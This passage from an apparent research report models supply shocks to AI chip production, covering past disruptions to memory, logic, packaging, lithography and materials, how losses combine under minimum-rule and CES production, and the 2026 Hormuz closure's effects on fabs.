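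The portfolio could plausibly include a fire or contamination that stops a fifth of HBM production for two months, which would remove about 3% of a year's supply. Customers could turn to the other two makers, but they have little to spare, and Micron was behind its rivals in meeting the speeds Nvidia wanted for HBM4.

Memory makers could also convert ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. Because HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per bit, the converted capacity would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Ordinary DRAM has also become about as profitable as HBM, so makers have less reason to switch.

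With Epoch AI's eight-week lag, AI chip sales would hold up for roughly two months after memory deliveries fell.

Some shocks affect future capacity instead of current output. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by concrete transport workers in June 2026 stalled construction at Samsung and SK Hynix fabs in South Korea. Existing lines kept running, but such a delay could prolong the chip shortage.

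### Logic and packaging

Three strong earthquakes since April 2024 have each stopped fabs in Taiwan for a few days. Chen and Lin report that after the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 3, 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours and expected to make up most of the lost production. All its fabs returned to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The same earthquake reduced the quarter's DRAM output by about 1%. Stocks were abundant, demand was weak, and the HBM lines in Japan and South Korea were unaffected, according to Shilov's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* (2024).

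Estimates of the damage from the January 2025 earthquake vary. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives 10,000 to 20,000 wafers, or 0.3–0.6% of the 3.4 million that TSMC processes in a quarter. A Taiwanese newspaper cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) gives more than 55,000, or about 1.6%. TSMC (2025) estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, roughly $160 million, and left its outlook for the year unchanged. Spread over 55,000 wafers, that loss is about $3,000 each, which is low for advanced wafers, so either insurance covered much of the damage or the newspaper's figure is too high.

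The magnitude 7.0 earthquake of December 2025 struck off Taiwan's north-east coast, far from most of TSMC's advanced lines. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) reports that TSMC expected to be close to full production within two days, while a large memory fab in Taoyuan needed at least three to five days. Spare capacity and inventory kept the effect on the quarter's output negligible, according to TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*.

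Now that TSMC's leading-edge lines are full, it can't easily make up lost wafers. The main buffer left is the wafers allocated to other customers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubin processors, if enough memory and packaging were available.

A stronger earthquake could stop half of leading-edge production for a month, cutting the year's output by about 4%. Sales of AI chips would start to fall about ten weeks after wafers stopped leaving the fabs.

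Packaging has fewer recorded disruptions, and no large stoppage of CoWoS since 2019 stands out. A fire in October 2020 at a plant of Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, worsened the substrate shortage, but it mainly affected substrates for phones and similar devices. A fire that closed a quarter of CoWoS capacity for two months would also remove about 4% of a year's packaging output, and finished-chip sales would fall about eight weeks later.

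Packaging has better second sources than HBM does. TSMC has sent CoWoS work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's alternative, EMIB. Each chip needs some redesign or testing before another supplier can package it, so these suppliers would help more in a six-month stoppage than in a six-week one.

### Lithography

The clearest recent scare was a fire in January 2022 at ASML's Berlin factory, which makes parts for its lithography machines. ASML expected no significant effect on the number of machines it delivered that year. A worse fire at ASML or a sole-source supplier, or a government export ban, could stop deliveries for a long time. Fabs would then have only their existing machines and spare parts to rely on.

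The effect on chip output would build slowly. Suppose fabs expand by 30% a year and a new machine takes a year to reach full production. If machine deliveries stop for a year, chip output follows the original plan during that year. Output then stays flat over the following year and ends it 23% below plan.

Losing ASML's servicing would reduce capacity sooner. If 2% of the remaining machines failed each month and nobody could repair them, capacity would be 4% lower after two months and 22% lower after a year. The 2% is only an example, and fabs could slow the decline by using broken machines for parts. A portfolio model should represent this as a gradual loss of capacity, since a sudden drop would overstate the early losses.

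### Materials

Hurricane Helene closed both quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, on September 26, 2024. The mines supply over 80% of the world's high-purity quartz, according to Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from this quartz. TechInsights notes that mines in other countries cannot match Spruce Pine's purity and volume. Having two suppliers gave little protection because both were in the same town.

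Even so, the hurricane caused no known loss of chips. Sibelco, which owns one of the mines, restarted production and shipments after about two weeks. Its finished stock had survived, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. The other owner, The Quartz Corp, took some weeks longer but expected no interruption for its customers.

A simple formula explains how such a large threat can do so little damage. Let $s$ be the share of supply that stops, $D$ the length of the stoppage in months, and $B$ the stocks that users hold, in months of normal use. If users can't find a substitute, they lose

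$$\max(0,\; sD-B)$$

months of production. For Spruce Pine, $s$ was about 0.8 and $D$ about half a month, so 0.4 months of stock, or twelve days' worth, was enough to prevent any loss. If the mines had stayed shut for six months and users had held three months of stock, the same formula gives a loss of 1.8 months.

Inventories helped again in 2022, when Russia's invasion stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography lasers. Chipmakers also relied on other suppliers. Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of three chemicals to South Korea similarly threatened Samsung and SK Hynix, but both companies kept producing while they looked for alternatives.

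China's export controls on gallium and germanium, which began in August 2023, matter less for AI chips than China's dominance in producing both metals suggests, because AI processors and HBM are made mainly of silicon. Data centres need the two metals for other components, such as optical links and power electronics.

Material supplies can therefore suffer very large shocks, which take weeks to many months to affect chip production. A quartz shortage takes much longer to affect it than a shortage of photoresist or gas, because quartz is stocked several production steps before the chip.

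### The record since 2019

The table includes flash memory because its plants face many of the same hazards as DRAM plants. It leaves out accidents at factories that make older logic chips, such as the 2021 fire at Renesas, a supplier to Japanese carmakers.

| Date | Input | Cause | Supply threatened | Output lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | Logic | Contaminated photoresist at TSMC | One large fab | About 7% of TSMC's quarterly revenue, mostly made up later | Weeks |
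| Jun 2019 | Flash memory | Power cut at Kioxia plant | Much of Kioxia's output | At least 4% of a quarter | About a month |
| Jul 2019 | Materials | Japan's export curbs on South Korea | Three chemicals for Korean chipmakers | None known | Until 2023 |
| Oct 2020 | Packaging | Fire at Unimicron | One substrate plant | Unclear | Months |
| May 2021 | Logic | Taiwan power station failure | Fabs in Tainan | Negligible | Hours |
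| Jan 2022 | Lithography | Fire at ASML's Berlin factory | Parts for EUV machines | No significant loss | Weeks |
| Feb 2022 | Flash memory | Contamination at Kioxia and Western Digital | About a third of world flash | 8–10% of a quarter | Weeks |
| Mar 2022 | Materials | War in Ukraine | About half of chip-grade neon | None known | Prolonged |
| Aug 2023 | Materials | China's export licences | Most gallium and germanium | None known | Years |
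| Apr 2024 | Logic, memory | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | Fabs across Taiwan | 1% of a quarter's DRAM; most logic made up | Three days at TSMC |
| Jul 2024 | Memory | Strike by about 5,000 Samsung workers | Samsung's memory output | None known | Weeks |
| Sep 2024 | Materials | Hurricane Helene | Over 80% of high-purity quartz | None known | About two weeks to first restart |
| Jan 2025 | Logic | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | TSMC's fabs in Tainan | 0.3–1.6% of TSMC's quarter | Two days at its main advanced fab |
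| Dec 2025 | Logic, memory | Magnitude 7.0 earthquake | Fabs in northern Taiwan | Negligible | Two to five days |
| Apr–May 2026 | Memory | Samsung walkout and planned strike | 3–4% of DRAM | About 0.02% of a quarter's DRAM | One shift |
| Jun 2026 | Memory | Two fires at SK Hynix | A major new HBM fab | No major loss known | Minutes for the second fire |
| Jun 2026 | Memory | Korean concrete transport strike | New Samsung and SK Hynix fabs | Construction time only | Unclear |
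| Oct 2026 | Memory | Planned one-day strike at Micron | Micron's Taoyuan plant | Unclear | One day |

Evertiq's *Taiwan power outage has no impact on memory fabs* covers the power station failure, which cut power to some logic fabs but left memory production unaffected.

### From the record to yearly rates

These events span 7.9 years. In the next table, every event counts as a threatened loss, and the two earthquakes that hit both logic and memory count once for each. An actual loss means at least 1% of a quarter's world production of the input or, for lithography and materials, of the chips that depend on them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume that events occur independently and at a constant rate.

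| Input | Threatened losses | Rate per year | Actual losses | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, including flash | 9 | 1.1 (0.5–2.2) | 3 | 0.4 (0.1–1.1) |
| Logic | 5 | 0.6 (0.2–1.5) | 1 | 0.1 (0–0.7) |
| Packaging | 1 | 0.1 (0–0.7) | 0 | 0 (0–0.5) |
| Lithography | 1 | 0.1 (0–0.7) | 0 | 0 (0–0.5) |
| Materials | 4 | 0.5 (0.1–1.3) | 0 | 0 (0–0.5) |

The ranges in the table are too wide to show whether packaging is safer than logic. Observing no events doesn't justify a hazard rate of zero, because an event with a true rate of 0.2 a year has about a one in five chance of not happening in 7.9 years.

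Several of the counts depend on judgement. The January 2025 earthquake would be a second actual loss for logic if the newspaper's wafer estimate is right. The substrate fire counts only as a threat because the share of world production it affected is unclear. Two of the three actual losses in memory were in flash, so DRAM has only one, of about 1% of a quarter's output, and HBM has none. The four threats counted for materials exclude the US–China controls of October 2025 and the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which are better modelled as common causes.

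A different definition of a shock can change the rate several-fold. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) uses disruption indexes for 25 countries and 88 kinds of product, and counts a shock whenever an index rises in one month by at least one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. This happened in 10–15% of cases, or between one and two shocks a year for each country or product. Combining that rate with the damage from the Kioxia contamination would greatly exaggerate the risk.

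A constant rate looks doubtful for memory. Five of its nine threats came in the last twelve months, and if the nine were spread at random over the whole period, five or more would fall in the final year only about 0.3% of the time. The increase may be partly real, because unions have more to bargain for in a boom, but reporters also pay more attention to a ten-minute fire when memory is scarce. Older near misses are probably missing from the list, so the long-run rate may be higher than 1.1 threats a year and the recent increase smaller than it looks.

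The sizes of these losses are easier to interpret than their rates. The largest loss, from the 2022 flash contamination, was 8–10% of a quarter's output, or 2–2.5% of a year's. A 20% annual chance of losing a tenth of the year's AI chips therefore assumes a larger loss than any in this record. The record doesn't rule out that risk, because there would still be a 17% chance of seeing no such loss in 7.9 years.

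Past losses also understate what the same events would do now. The April 2024 earthquake reduced a quarter's DRAM output by 1%, and customers barely noticed because stocks were high. Without stocks, they would have been 1% short. Hurricane Helene would have caused the loss of 0.4 months of production, or about 3% of a year's, if there had been no stocks of quartz. A portfolio model can keep the historical rates of earthquakes and storms but should let the damage depend on the stocks and spare capacity in each simulated year.

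## How do losses combine when any one input can limit output?

AI chipmakers combine processors, memory and packaging in nearly fixed amounts, so the scarcest input limits how many chips they can make. When two inputs fall short together, output falls by about as much as the worse shortfall alone would cause, so a model that adds the two losses overestimates the damage. The effect of any single loss depends on how much spare supply of that input there was and how long chipmakers have to find substitutes. Which inputs have spare supply has changed since 2024.

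### The minimum rule

Economists call production with a fixed recipe Leontief production, after the economist Wassily Leontief. Let $S_i$ be the amount of input $i$ that AI chipmakers can obtain in a year, and $n_i$ the amount that each chip needs. The number of chips they can make is

$$Q=\min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}.$$

Suppose HBM supply and packaging capacity are each enough for 10 million chips. If both fall by a fifth, each still supports 8 million chips, so output falls by 20%. Multiplying the surviving shares would overstate the loss as 36% ($1-0.8\times0.8$), and adding the losses would overstate it as 40%.

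Multiplying the fractions that remain after each loss is correct when a shock ruins work in progress. If a packaging attempt fails, the manufacturer has to discard the processor and memory already attached, and Epoch AI counts them as used up. So if HBM supply falls by a fifth and contamination also ruins a fifth of the packages, the output of good chips falls to 64% of its usual level (0.8 × 0.8).

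Adding the losses can be right when the shocks come one after another, but it depends on the order. Suppose packaging loses a fifth of its capacity in one quarter, and HBM makers lose a fifth of their output in the next. Chipmakers can store the HBM they couldn't package and use it the next quarter, so they lose only a fifth of one quarter's chips. If the HBM shock comes first, they lose a fifth of each quarter's chips, because they can't save unused packaging capacity for later.

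The choice of rule has a large effect on a portfolio. Take five inputs with no slack, each with an independent 20% chance of losing a tenth of its supply for the year. Adding the losses gives an average loss of 10% of chip output. Under the minimum rule, output falls by a tenth whenever at least one shock occurs, which happens in 67% of years, so the average loss is 6.7%. (Correlated shocks would change this figure again.)

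### Slack and the other buyers

Few inputs are exactly as scarce as each other. If $k_i$ is the slack in input $i$ and $L_i$ the share of supply lost, the minimum rule becomes

$$\frac{Q}{Q_0}=\min\left(1,\;\min_i\frac{1-L_i}{1-k_i}\right),$$

where $Q_0$ is normal output. With 10% slack, a 10% loss costs nothing and a 20% loss costs 11% of output.

For AI chipmakers, slack is mostly supply that other buyers currently take. In an early estimate for 2025, Epoch AI found that the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If AI chips use a share $u$ of an input, no supply is idle, and AI companies can outbid everyone else, the slack is $1-u$.

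At the end of 2025, the four designers were using about 97% of HBM, so almost all of a 20% loss in HBM supply would have passed through to AI chips. If the designers had bought every remaining stack, they would still have had only 80/97 of their normal supply, a fall of about 18%. If all buyers had taken the same cut, the fall would have been 20%.

A 20% loss of advanced logic wafers could leave AI chip output unchanged if AI chip designers outbid other buyers. For every 100 wafers produced before the loss, 80 would remain, and the designers would need 12 of them. Other buyers would have 68 instead of 88, a fall of 23%. Apple would probably be the main company the designers had to outbid, since it used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

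AI companies can afford to outbid phone makers because logic is a small part of what they spend. It made up $7.0 billion of the four designers' $52.1 billion component bill in 2025, so doubling every wafer price would have raised the bill by about 13%. Doubling HBM prices would have raised it by 60% and brought little extra memory, because there are few other buyers to outbid.

But outbidding other customers takes time, because contracts are already in place and chip designs have to be adapted. In the first weeks after a fab stops, AI designers may have to share the cut in supply with other customers, so a modeller could start with a 20% loss for logic and reduce it to zero over the following months.

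Not all the supply that goes to other buyers counts as slack. Epoch AI warns that the share it cannot assign to the four designers may include other companies' AI chips, idle capacity, hidden stocks and errors in its own estimates. If the other buyers are also making AI chips, outbidding them moves computing power between companies without protecting the world total.

A shortage can hurt some AI companies much more than others. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while the market doubled. If Nvidia could also increase its share during a disruption, most of the loss would fall on Google, Amazon and AMD. A model of one leading AI company's progress would need to specify whose chips that company uses.

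### Why Epoch AI's two estimates differ

Epoch AI's later component dataset gives somewhat lower shares for 2025, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of advanced logic (11% in the post that launched the dataset). Most of the difference in the logic share comes from the choice of dates.

In its estimate with the higher shares, Epoch AI assumed that fabs make a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships. It therefore compared 2025's chips with the 3.2–3.5 million wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. The later dataset shortens the lag to ten weeks and counts supply by calendar quarter, which gives about 3.8 million wafers for 2025. Because production was growing quickly, the earlier window contains fewer wafers, so the same number of AI chips takes up a larger share of them. Dividing the same wafer use by the larger total lowers the share from 12% to about 10.5%.

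Packaging and memory show the same effect. The earlier estimate used a CoWoS supply of 580,000–625,000 wafers and an HBM market of $31.6 billion, compared with roughly 645,000 wafers and $35 billion in the later dataset. The earlier method also assumed that half of the unfinished chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories had already reached packaging, while the later one uses 70% for Nvidia.

For logic, the choice between 10% and 12% hardly matters, because slack is large either way. The exact share matters more for packaging. At 87%, AI companies that outbid everyone else would lose 8% of their packaging in a 20% shock, and at 93% they would lose 14%. A model should draw these shares from a range.

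### The binding input changes from year to year

Packaging was the input that limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its monthly CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers to 66,000 during 2025, and memory became the tighter limit. Nvidia's newer chips also needed far more memory, with 288 gigabytes of HBM in a B300 compared with 80 in the H100 of 2022.

US export controls accelerated the change. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. The share of HBM going to buyers other than the four designers then fell from 36% to 15% in one quarter. Much of that 36% was slack for American designers, but not for the world's AI industry, because Chinese buyers also wanted it for AI chips.

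The table applies the same 20% loss to each input at different dates and assumes that AI companies can outbid all other buyers. The 2026 and 2027 figures are forecasts that Chiam and colleagues made in March 2026. These forecasts cover only TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and include AI servers' central processors and networking chips, so they are not directly comparable with the 10% for 2025.

| Date | Input | Share used for AI | AI supply lost in a 20% shock |
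|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | CoWoS packaging | 98% | 18% |
| Late 2024 | HBM | 64% | 0% |
| Late 2025 | CoWoS packaging | 84% | 5% |
| Late 2025 | HBM | 97% | 18% |
| 2025 | Advanced logic | 10% | 0% |
| 2026 | 3-nanometre logic | just under 60% | 0% |
| 2027 | 3-nanometre logic | 86% | 7% |

A portfolio's weights therefore have to change by year. A forecaster who set them in late 2024 would have treated a fire at a packaging plant as a serious threat to AI and a fire at a memory plant as a minor one. By late 2025, the memory fire was the greater threat. Each simulated year needs its own estimate of AI's share of every input, with a wider range for later years.

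Forecasters disagree about which input limits AI chips most in 2026. Epoch AI says it is memory, and expects logic supply to tighten over the next few years. Chiam and colleagues already describe 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest, and memory as the next. TSMC lacks finished factory space for new equipment, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years.

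The two views may be compatible, because logic and memory could both be close to limiting output. Losing supply of either one would then reduce output, while adding supply of only one would raise it little. Packaging may also be close to the limit, because according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of 3-nanometre wafers it can make. Suppliers have little reason to build capacity that a shortage elsewhere would leave idle, so a long boom tends to remove slack from several inputs. This makes a portfolio of supply shocks more dangerous, because more of the shocks can reduce output on their own.

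Broad categories can also hide a shortage. In mid-2025, stocks of the CoWoS version that older chips use built up, while the version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips stayed scarce. If chips can't switch between versions, a model should treat the versions as separate inputs.

### Stocks and redesign

The minimum rule is too strict when chipmakers hold stocks of inputs. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials at the end of January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory belongs to its AI chip business and that HBM makes up 30–70% of that business's raw materials, which implies $0.8–2.1 billion of unused memory. Nvidia was using roughly $8.4 billion of HBM a quarter in late 2025, so this stock would have lasted one to three weeks.

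A complete halt in HBM production would exhaust the stock almost at once. But if a fire stopped a fifth of HBM production for two months, Nvidia would lose about 1.7 weeks of supply, and its stock could cover most or all of that. A second such fire soon afterwards would reduce output by the full 1.7 weeks' worth, so a simulation has to carry stocks forward from one shock to the next.

Designers can also change how much of a scarce input each chip needs. Suppose a company planned to make 100 B300 chips and lost a fifth of its memory supply. It could still make 100 chips by producing 40 B300s and 60 of the older B200, which carries 192 gigabytes. But the average chip would have a fifth less memory, which matters for running large AI models. Counting chips would therefore understate the loss of useful computing power.

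The same caution applies to logic. Chiam and colleagues calculate that 5% of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 could yield about 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 300,000 of Google's TPU v7. The TPUs would not necessarily provide three times as much computing power, so a timeline model should measure lost output in computing power rather than chips.

Economists often describe partial substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

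$$\frac{Q}{Q_0}=\left(\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the supply of input $i$ as a fraction of normal, and $w_i$ is its normal share of total cost. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the minimum rule. At $\sigma=1$, output is a weighted geometric average of the inputs, so a shortage of a cheap input reduces output only slightly. When $\sigma$ is very large, producers can replace a lost input with any other of equal value.

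No published estimate of $\sigma$ for AI chips is available, but economists have measured it in other industries after natural disasters.

### Evidence from disasters

The strongest support for a value near zero comes from the earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011. American subsidiaries of Japanese companies suddenly lost parts from Japan, although their own factories were undamaged. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) compares these subsidiaries with other multinationals of similar size and industry.

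The subsidiaries' output fell by about the same percentage as their imports of parts and materials. Japanese inputs made up only about 22% of their costs, so output would have fallen far less than imports if substitution had been easy. The economists had no monthly output figures, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico instead and checked this measure against carmakers' production data. In May 2011, the exports were 53% below trend, and production at Japanese-owned car plants in North America was 59% below trend.

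They estimated elasticities from about 550 firms, using the six months before and after the disaster. For the Japanese subsidiaries, $\sigma$ was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the company's labour and equipment. For other firms that used Japanese materials, the elasticity between materials was 0.42–0.62. The subsidiaries bought many specialised parts from their parent companies, which probably explains why they found substitution harder. HBM made to Nvidia's specifications is more like those parts than ordinary materials.

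Substitution looks easier over a longer period. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the same disaster through the economy using supplier and customer records for about half of all Japanese firms. In the following year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms that bought from companies in the disaster area, by 2.8 points at those firms' customers, and by 3.1 points at suppliers to the disaster area.

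Carvalho and colleagues estimated a $\sigma$ of 1.18 between different materials over that year, and 0.60 between materials and labour or equipment. They cite a study of Indian factories that found values of 4.7 to 8 between broad groups of materials over seven years. The studies cover different firms and define materials differently, so time does not explain the whole difference. But companies can plausibly replace more inputs when they have years to redesign products and find suppliers.

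The figure of 1.18 is probably too high for AI chips. It rests on the assumption that all suppliers are equally easy to replace. Carvalho and colleagues warn that losing a bottleneck supplier with no good short-run alternative could do much more damage. TSMC and the three HBM makers are suppliers of this kind.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested how much that kind of dependence matters, using major US natural disasters between 1978 and 2013 and data on 2,051 customer firms. After a disaster hit one of a firm's suppliers, the firm's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

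The suppliers in the data accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, and the suppliers' sales growth fell by 3.3 to 4.5 points in the quarters after a disaster. If customers had lost sales in proportion to cost, their sales growth would have fallen by about 0.1 points. Under the minimum rule, it would have fallen by about as much as the suppliers' did. The measured fall was much closer to the minimum rule's prediction.

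The effect also appeared only when the supplier made specialised inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialisation by how standardised the industry's products were, by research spending and by patents. For every dollar of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards to make up the loss. AI chipmakers with production lines already at full capacity probably could not catch up either, so a short disruption could permanently reduce the number of chips installed.

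Together these results support using the minimum rule for the first six months of a disruption, after allowing for stocks and outbidding. If the disruption lasts longer, $\sigma$ could rise to 0.2–0.6 over the next year and higher after that. These ranges are a judgement based on other industries, so modellers should test how much their results depend on them.

### Why large losses do disproportionate damage

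Under a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, a 1% fall in one industry's productivity reduces an efficient economy's total output by 1% times that industry's sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed that this rule for small shocks can fail badly for large ones. Walmart and the US electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, but losing most of the country's electricity would do far more harm than losing most of Walmart, because shoppers have other stores.

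When an input is hard to replace, its price rises faster than its quantity falls. It takes up a growing share of spending, so each further percentage point lost costs more than the one before. For a simple case in which producers can't move resources between inputs, their result gives the approximate fall in the logarithm of output as

$$wz+\tfrac12\,w(1-w)\left(\frac1\sigma-1\right)z^2,\qquad z=-\ln(1-L),$$

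where $w$ is the input's share of cost and $L$ the share of it lost. The first term is the rule for small shocks. The second grows with the square of the shock and becomes very large when $\sigma$ is close to zero.

Packaging made up about 16% of the four designers' component costs in 2025. With $\sigma=0.2$ and a 20% loss of packaging, the first term is 3.6% and the second adds 1.3 percentage points. With a 50% loss, the second term is larger than the first. Baqaee and Farhi found a similar effect in the 1970s oil shocks, where including the second term raised the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

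HBM's share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025. A rising share can be a sign that an input is becoming more critical, but this rise partly reflects designers' decision to put more memory in each chip.

The extra damage also depends on how quickly labour and capital can move from one industry to another, as Baqaee explains in an essay in EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021). Memory makers can switch some ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but nobody can turn a phone factory into a CoWoS line within a few months.

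The effect can reverse for individual companies. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry can usually replace each other, so losing one does less damage. But all three HBM makers are sold out, so if one stopped, the other two could not quickly replace its output.

The next table compares the rules for a loss of packaging, with every other input at its normal level. The last two columns use the CES formula and packaging's 16% share of costs.

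| Packaging lost | Minimum rule, no slack | Minimum rule, 10% slack | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 31% |

For a loss as large as Taiwan's, the first three rules give almost the same answer, so a single-catastrophe model can use any of them. The choice matters in a portfolio model, because most of its shocks are of a size where the rules disagree. With 10% slack, five separate 10% losses in different years would not reduce chip output at all, while a single 50% loss would reduce one year's output by 44%. Without slack, and with no time to find substitutes, half a year's output would be lost in both cases.

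## Do shared geopolitical causes make the total loss worse?

Shared causes can make the total loss larger or smaller. An event that disrupts several different inputs usually reduces chip output less than separate events would, because under the minimum rule a second shortage in the same year adds little to the first. But if an event disrupts several suppliers of the same input, the loss can be far larger, because customers have nobody else to buy from. Two recent crises affected many inputs at once, though neither is known to have reduced AI chip output.

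### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) estimates that the closure disrupted about a third of the world's helium supply, a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a tenth of its oil.

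Fabs use helium to cool wafers and have no affordable substitute for it. South Korean chipmakers had bought around 65% of their helium from Qatar, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Helium supply crisis hits semiconductor industry amid Hormuz blockade*. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan's chipmakers took nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, but TrendForce cites a Taiwanese report that puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at only about 30%. The two figures may cover different gases or buyers, so a modeller should treat Taiwan's dependence as uncertain.

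The closure also threatened the fabs' power supply. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, and by early April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%. In the third week of the war, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* cited a Bloomberg report that Taiwan was on the verge of an energy and materials crisis.

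Iran also hit Gulf data centres belonging to Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, and it threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale data centre under construction for OpenAI. Gulf investors had reportedly put $300 billion into AI, and the loss of oil and gas income could reduce how much they invest next.

So one war threatened a material, a source of power, some of the data centers that house AI chips and some of the money that pays for them. A portfolio model that drew these four shocks independently would almost never produce all of them in the same month.

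### Did the fabs outbid everyone else?

In April, Epoch AI judged that even a closure lasting many more months would probably not interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers could outbid other buyers. TSMC's electricity bill was under 3% of its revenue in 2024, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its fabs. One estimate put chipmakers' share of world helium use at 24%, which leaves about 76% slack under the minimum rule. If a third of the helium supply were lost, the rest would still be nearly three times what chipmakers needed.

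Epoch AI expected more trouble elsewhere. Higher power costs could stop some planned data centres in Europe and Asia, although cheap domestic gas protected American ones. It thought the most important direct effect might be on Gulf investment, but that investment is tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's annual capital spending could soon pass $1 trillion.

The closure has lasted much longer than the first ceasefire suggested. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce on April 8. In June, *Hormuz Is Reopening. Shipping's Old Playbook Isn't* (Morgan, 2026) described reports of a deal, but the fighting escalated again in July. By December 3, ships with their transponders on were crossing at 6% of the pre-war rate, according to *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026).

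That figure overstates the loss, because many ships now cross with their transponders off. *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that Qatar was loading LNG tankers at roughly half the pre-war pace in early November, and that European gas prices were still more than double their pre-war level. *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (Rahman, 2026) reports projected November exports of 3.3 million tonnes.

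TSMC's fabs kept running. In April its finance chief expected no near-term effect from helium or hydrogen shortages, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) then reported that revenue had grown 12% in a quarter and that the company's factories were running closer to full capacity. Euronews' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports a 68.7% rise in profit. The increase in factory use means that TSMC was not short of gas or power. Record profits alone would prove little, since shortages raise prices.

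The shortage affected other chipmakers but did not stop their work. GlobalFoundries, which makes older kinds of chip, expected it to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant shutting down. A supplier to the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor was rationing deliveries.

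Helium stocks cannot explain this result. TSMC held a little over two months' supply, and stored helium leaks at roughly 1% a day. Sixty days' stock would have lasted about 52 days if TSMC had lost 88% of its supply and replaced none of it, or about 110 days if it had lost 30%. The closure has now lasted more than nine months, so TSMC must have found other suppliers, recycled more gas or both.

Epoch AI's judgement about the fabs has therefore held up well so far. The evidence is strongest for TSMC and weaker for HBM. SK Hynix said there was almost no chance of the shortage affecting it, but that was a forecast made in March, in the first days of the war.

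The closure shows why a modeller needs to know how much slack each input has before worrying about correlation. Helium and electricity came under pressure together, but neither became the input that limited AI chip output, so the two shocks together reduced output no more than either would have alone.

### The US–China dispute of October 2025

The dispute of autumn 2025 spread from one input to another through retaliation. On September 29 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist, which included Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, and on October 4 China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips.

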